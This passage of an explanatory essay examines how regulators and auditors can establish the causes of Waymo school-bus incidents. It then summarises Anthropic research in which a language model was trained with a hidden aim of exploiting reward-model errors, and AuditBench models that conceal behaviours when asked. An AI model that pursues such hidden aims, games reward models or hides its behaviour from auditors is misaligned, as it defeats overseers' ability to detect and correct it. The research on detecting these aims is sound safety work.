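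To a bystander, this would have looked just like the fault in the recall, because the car stopped and then left too soon, but here the software had received a false answer from a human assistant. The assistant was in effect part of the car's perception, which makes the case more like Car A than Car D. If the car drove on because of that answer, giving school buses top priority in the software would not have prevented it, since the answer was that no bus with active signals was there. The preliminary report doesn't explain why the software needed the assistant's input, and the NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause.

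On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether a software fix for school bus incidents was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the query replaces the earlier evaluation and is not a finding against the company. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix. That is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the fix had no effect, because we would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it to compare the two periods.

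Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If its cars had met 3,000 stopped buses in that time, and those encounters were a fair sample, the citation rate would probably be below 0.1%. But the rate of illegal passing could be higher, because some violations don't lead to a citation, including the first known case of the original fault, on 22 September 2025.

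The public record gives a fairly clear cause for the incidents in the recall and a partial one for 12 January. It doesn't show how many of the others involved a failure to recognise the bus's signals, a wrong rule or a wrong answer from a person. One purpose of the new query, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, is to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports".

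### A blind audit of a language model

An auditing method is hard to judge on these cars because nobody outside the companies knows the right answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by giving a language model a hidden aim and asking other people to find it.

The aim involved reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model then exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models would score highly.

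Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. They had to find any worrying behaviour and explain what caused it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and its training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into features that people can try to name. Conversation alone could reveal that the model put chocolate in odd places, but not whether it did so from a taste for chocolate or to please reward models, just as Car B's driving fits two different histories.

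Only one team had restricted access, so the result is weak evidence about how much the extra access helped. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell which mattered more. The researchers had also taught the model its aim partly through documents describing the errors, which gave the teams something unusually explicit to search for. If a model picked up an unwanted aim by accident, its training data might contain no such description.

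Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers gave the same problem to AI agents with similar tools. The agents found the hidden aim in about one in eight individual investigations. When the researchers pooled the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to about four in ten.

*AuditBench* (2026) extended the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not admit to when asked. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigating agent did best with tools that used other models to generate a wide variety of prompts. Models were easier to audit when they had learned their behaviour from documents than from examples. Questioning a model can therefore still be useful despite the fourth team's failure, especially if the auditor can ask many different questions.

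### The access that each claim requires

An auditor should match her claims to the access she had. For the cars, the main claims require the following.

| Claim | Access needed |
|---|---|
| The car stops at the kinds of red lamp tested | The car, and control over where and when to test it |
| Its state carries information about the lamp's colour | Logged states, with an independent record of the lamps |
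| Its planner treats a 1 as a reason to stop | A way to set the state and watch the plan, with other inputs such as the flag held fixed |
| Its planner has lost the rule it learned | The training data, the loss and dated copies of the weights |
| It departs from its designers' plan | The specification that applied at the time |
| No hidden condition makes it run a red light | For a large trained network, no known access is enough |

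To check the last claim, an auditor with the weights and training data can search for suspicious conditions as well as wait for them to occur on the road. If she finds none, she can report what she searched for, but she can't promise that none exists.

A log isn't enough to establish the third claim, because it records only the situations that happened to arise. A company that won't release its software could let the auditor specify the interventions and watch its engineers carry them out. She would still need a way to confirm that the version they tested was the one in use on the road.

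A regulator can demand much of this material. Under the law cited in NHTSA's letter, Tesla could face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to answer fully, but it could ask the agency to keep its answers confidential. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found 55 documents on the agency's page for the investigation of crashes in poor visibility. Nearly all were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.
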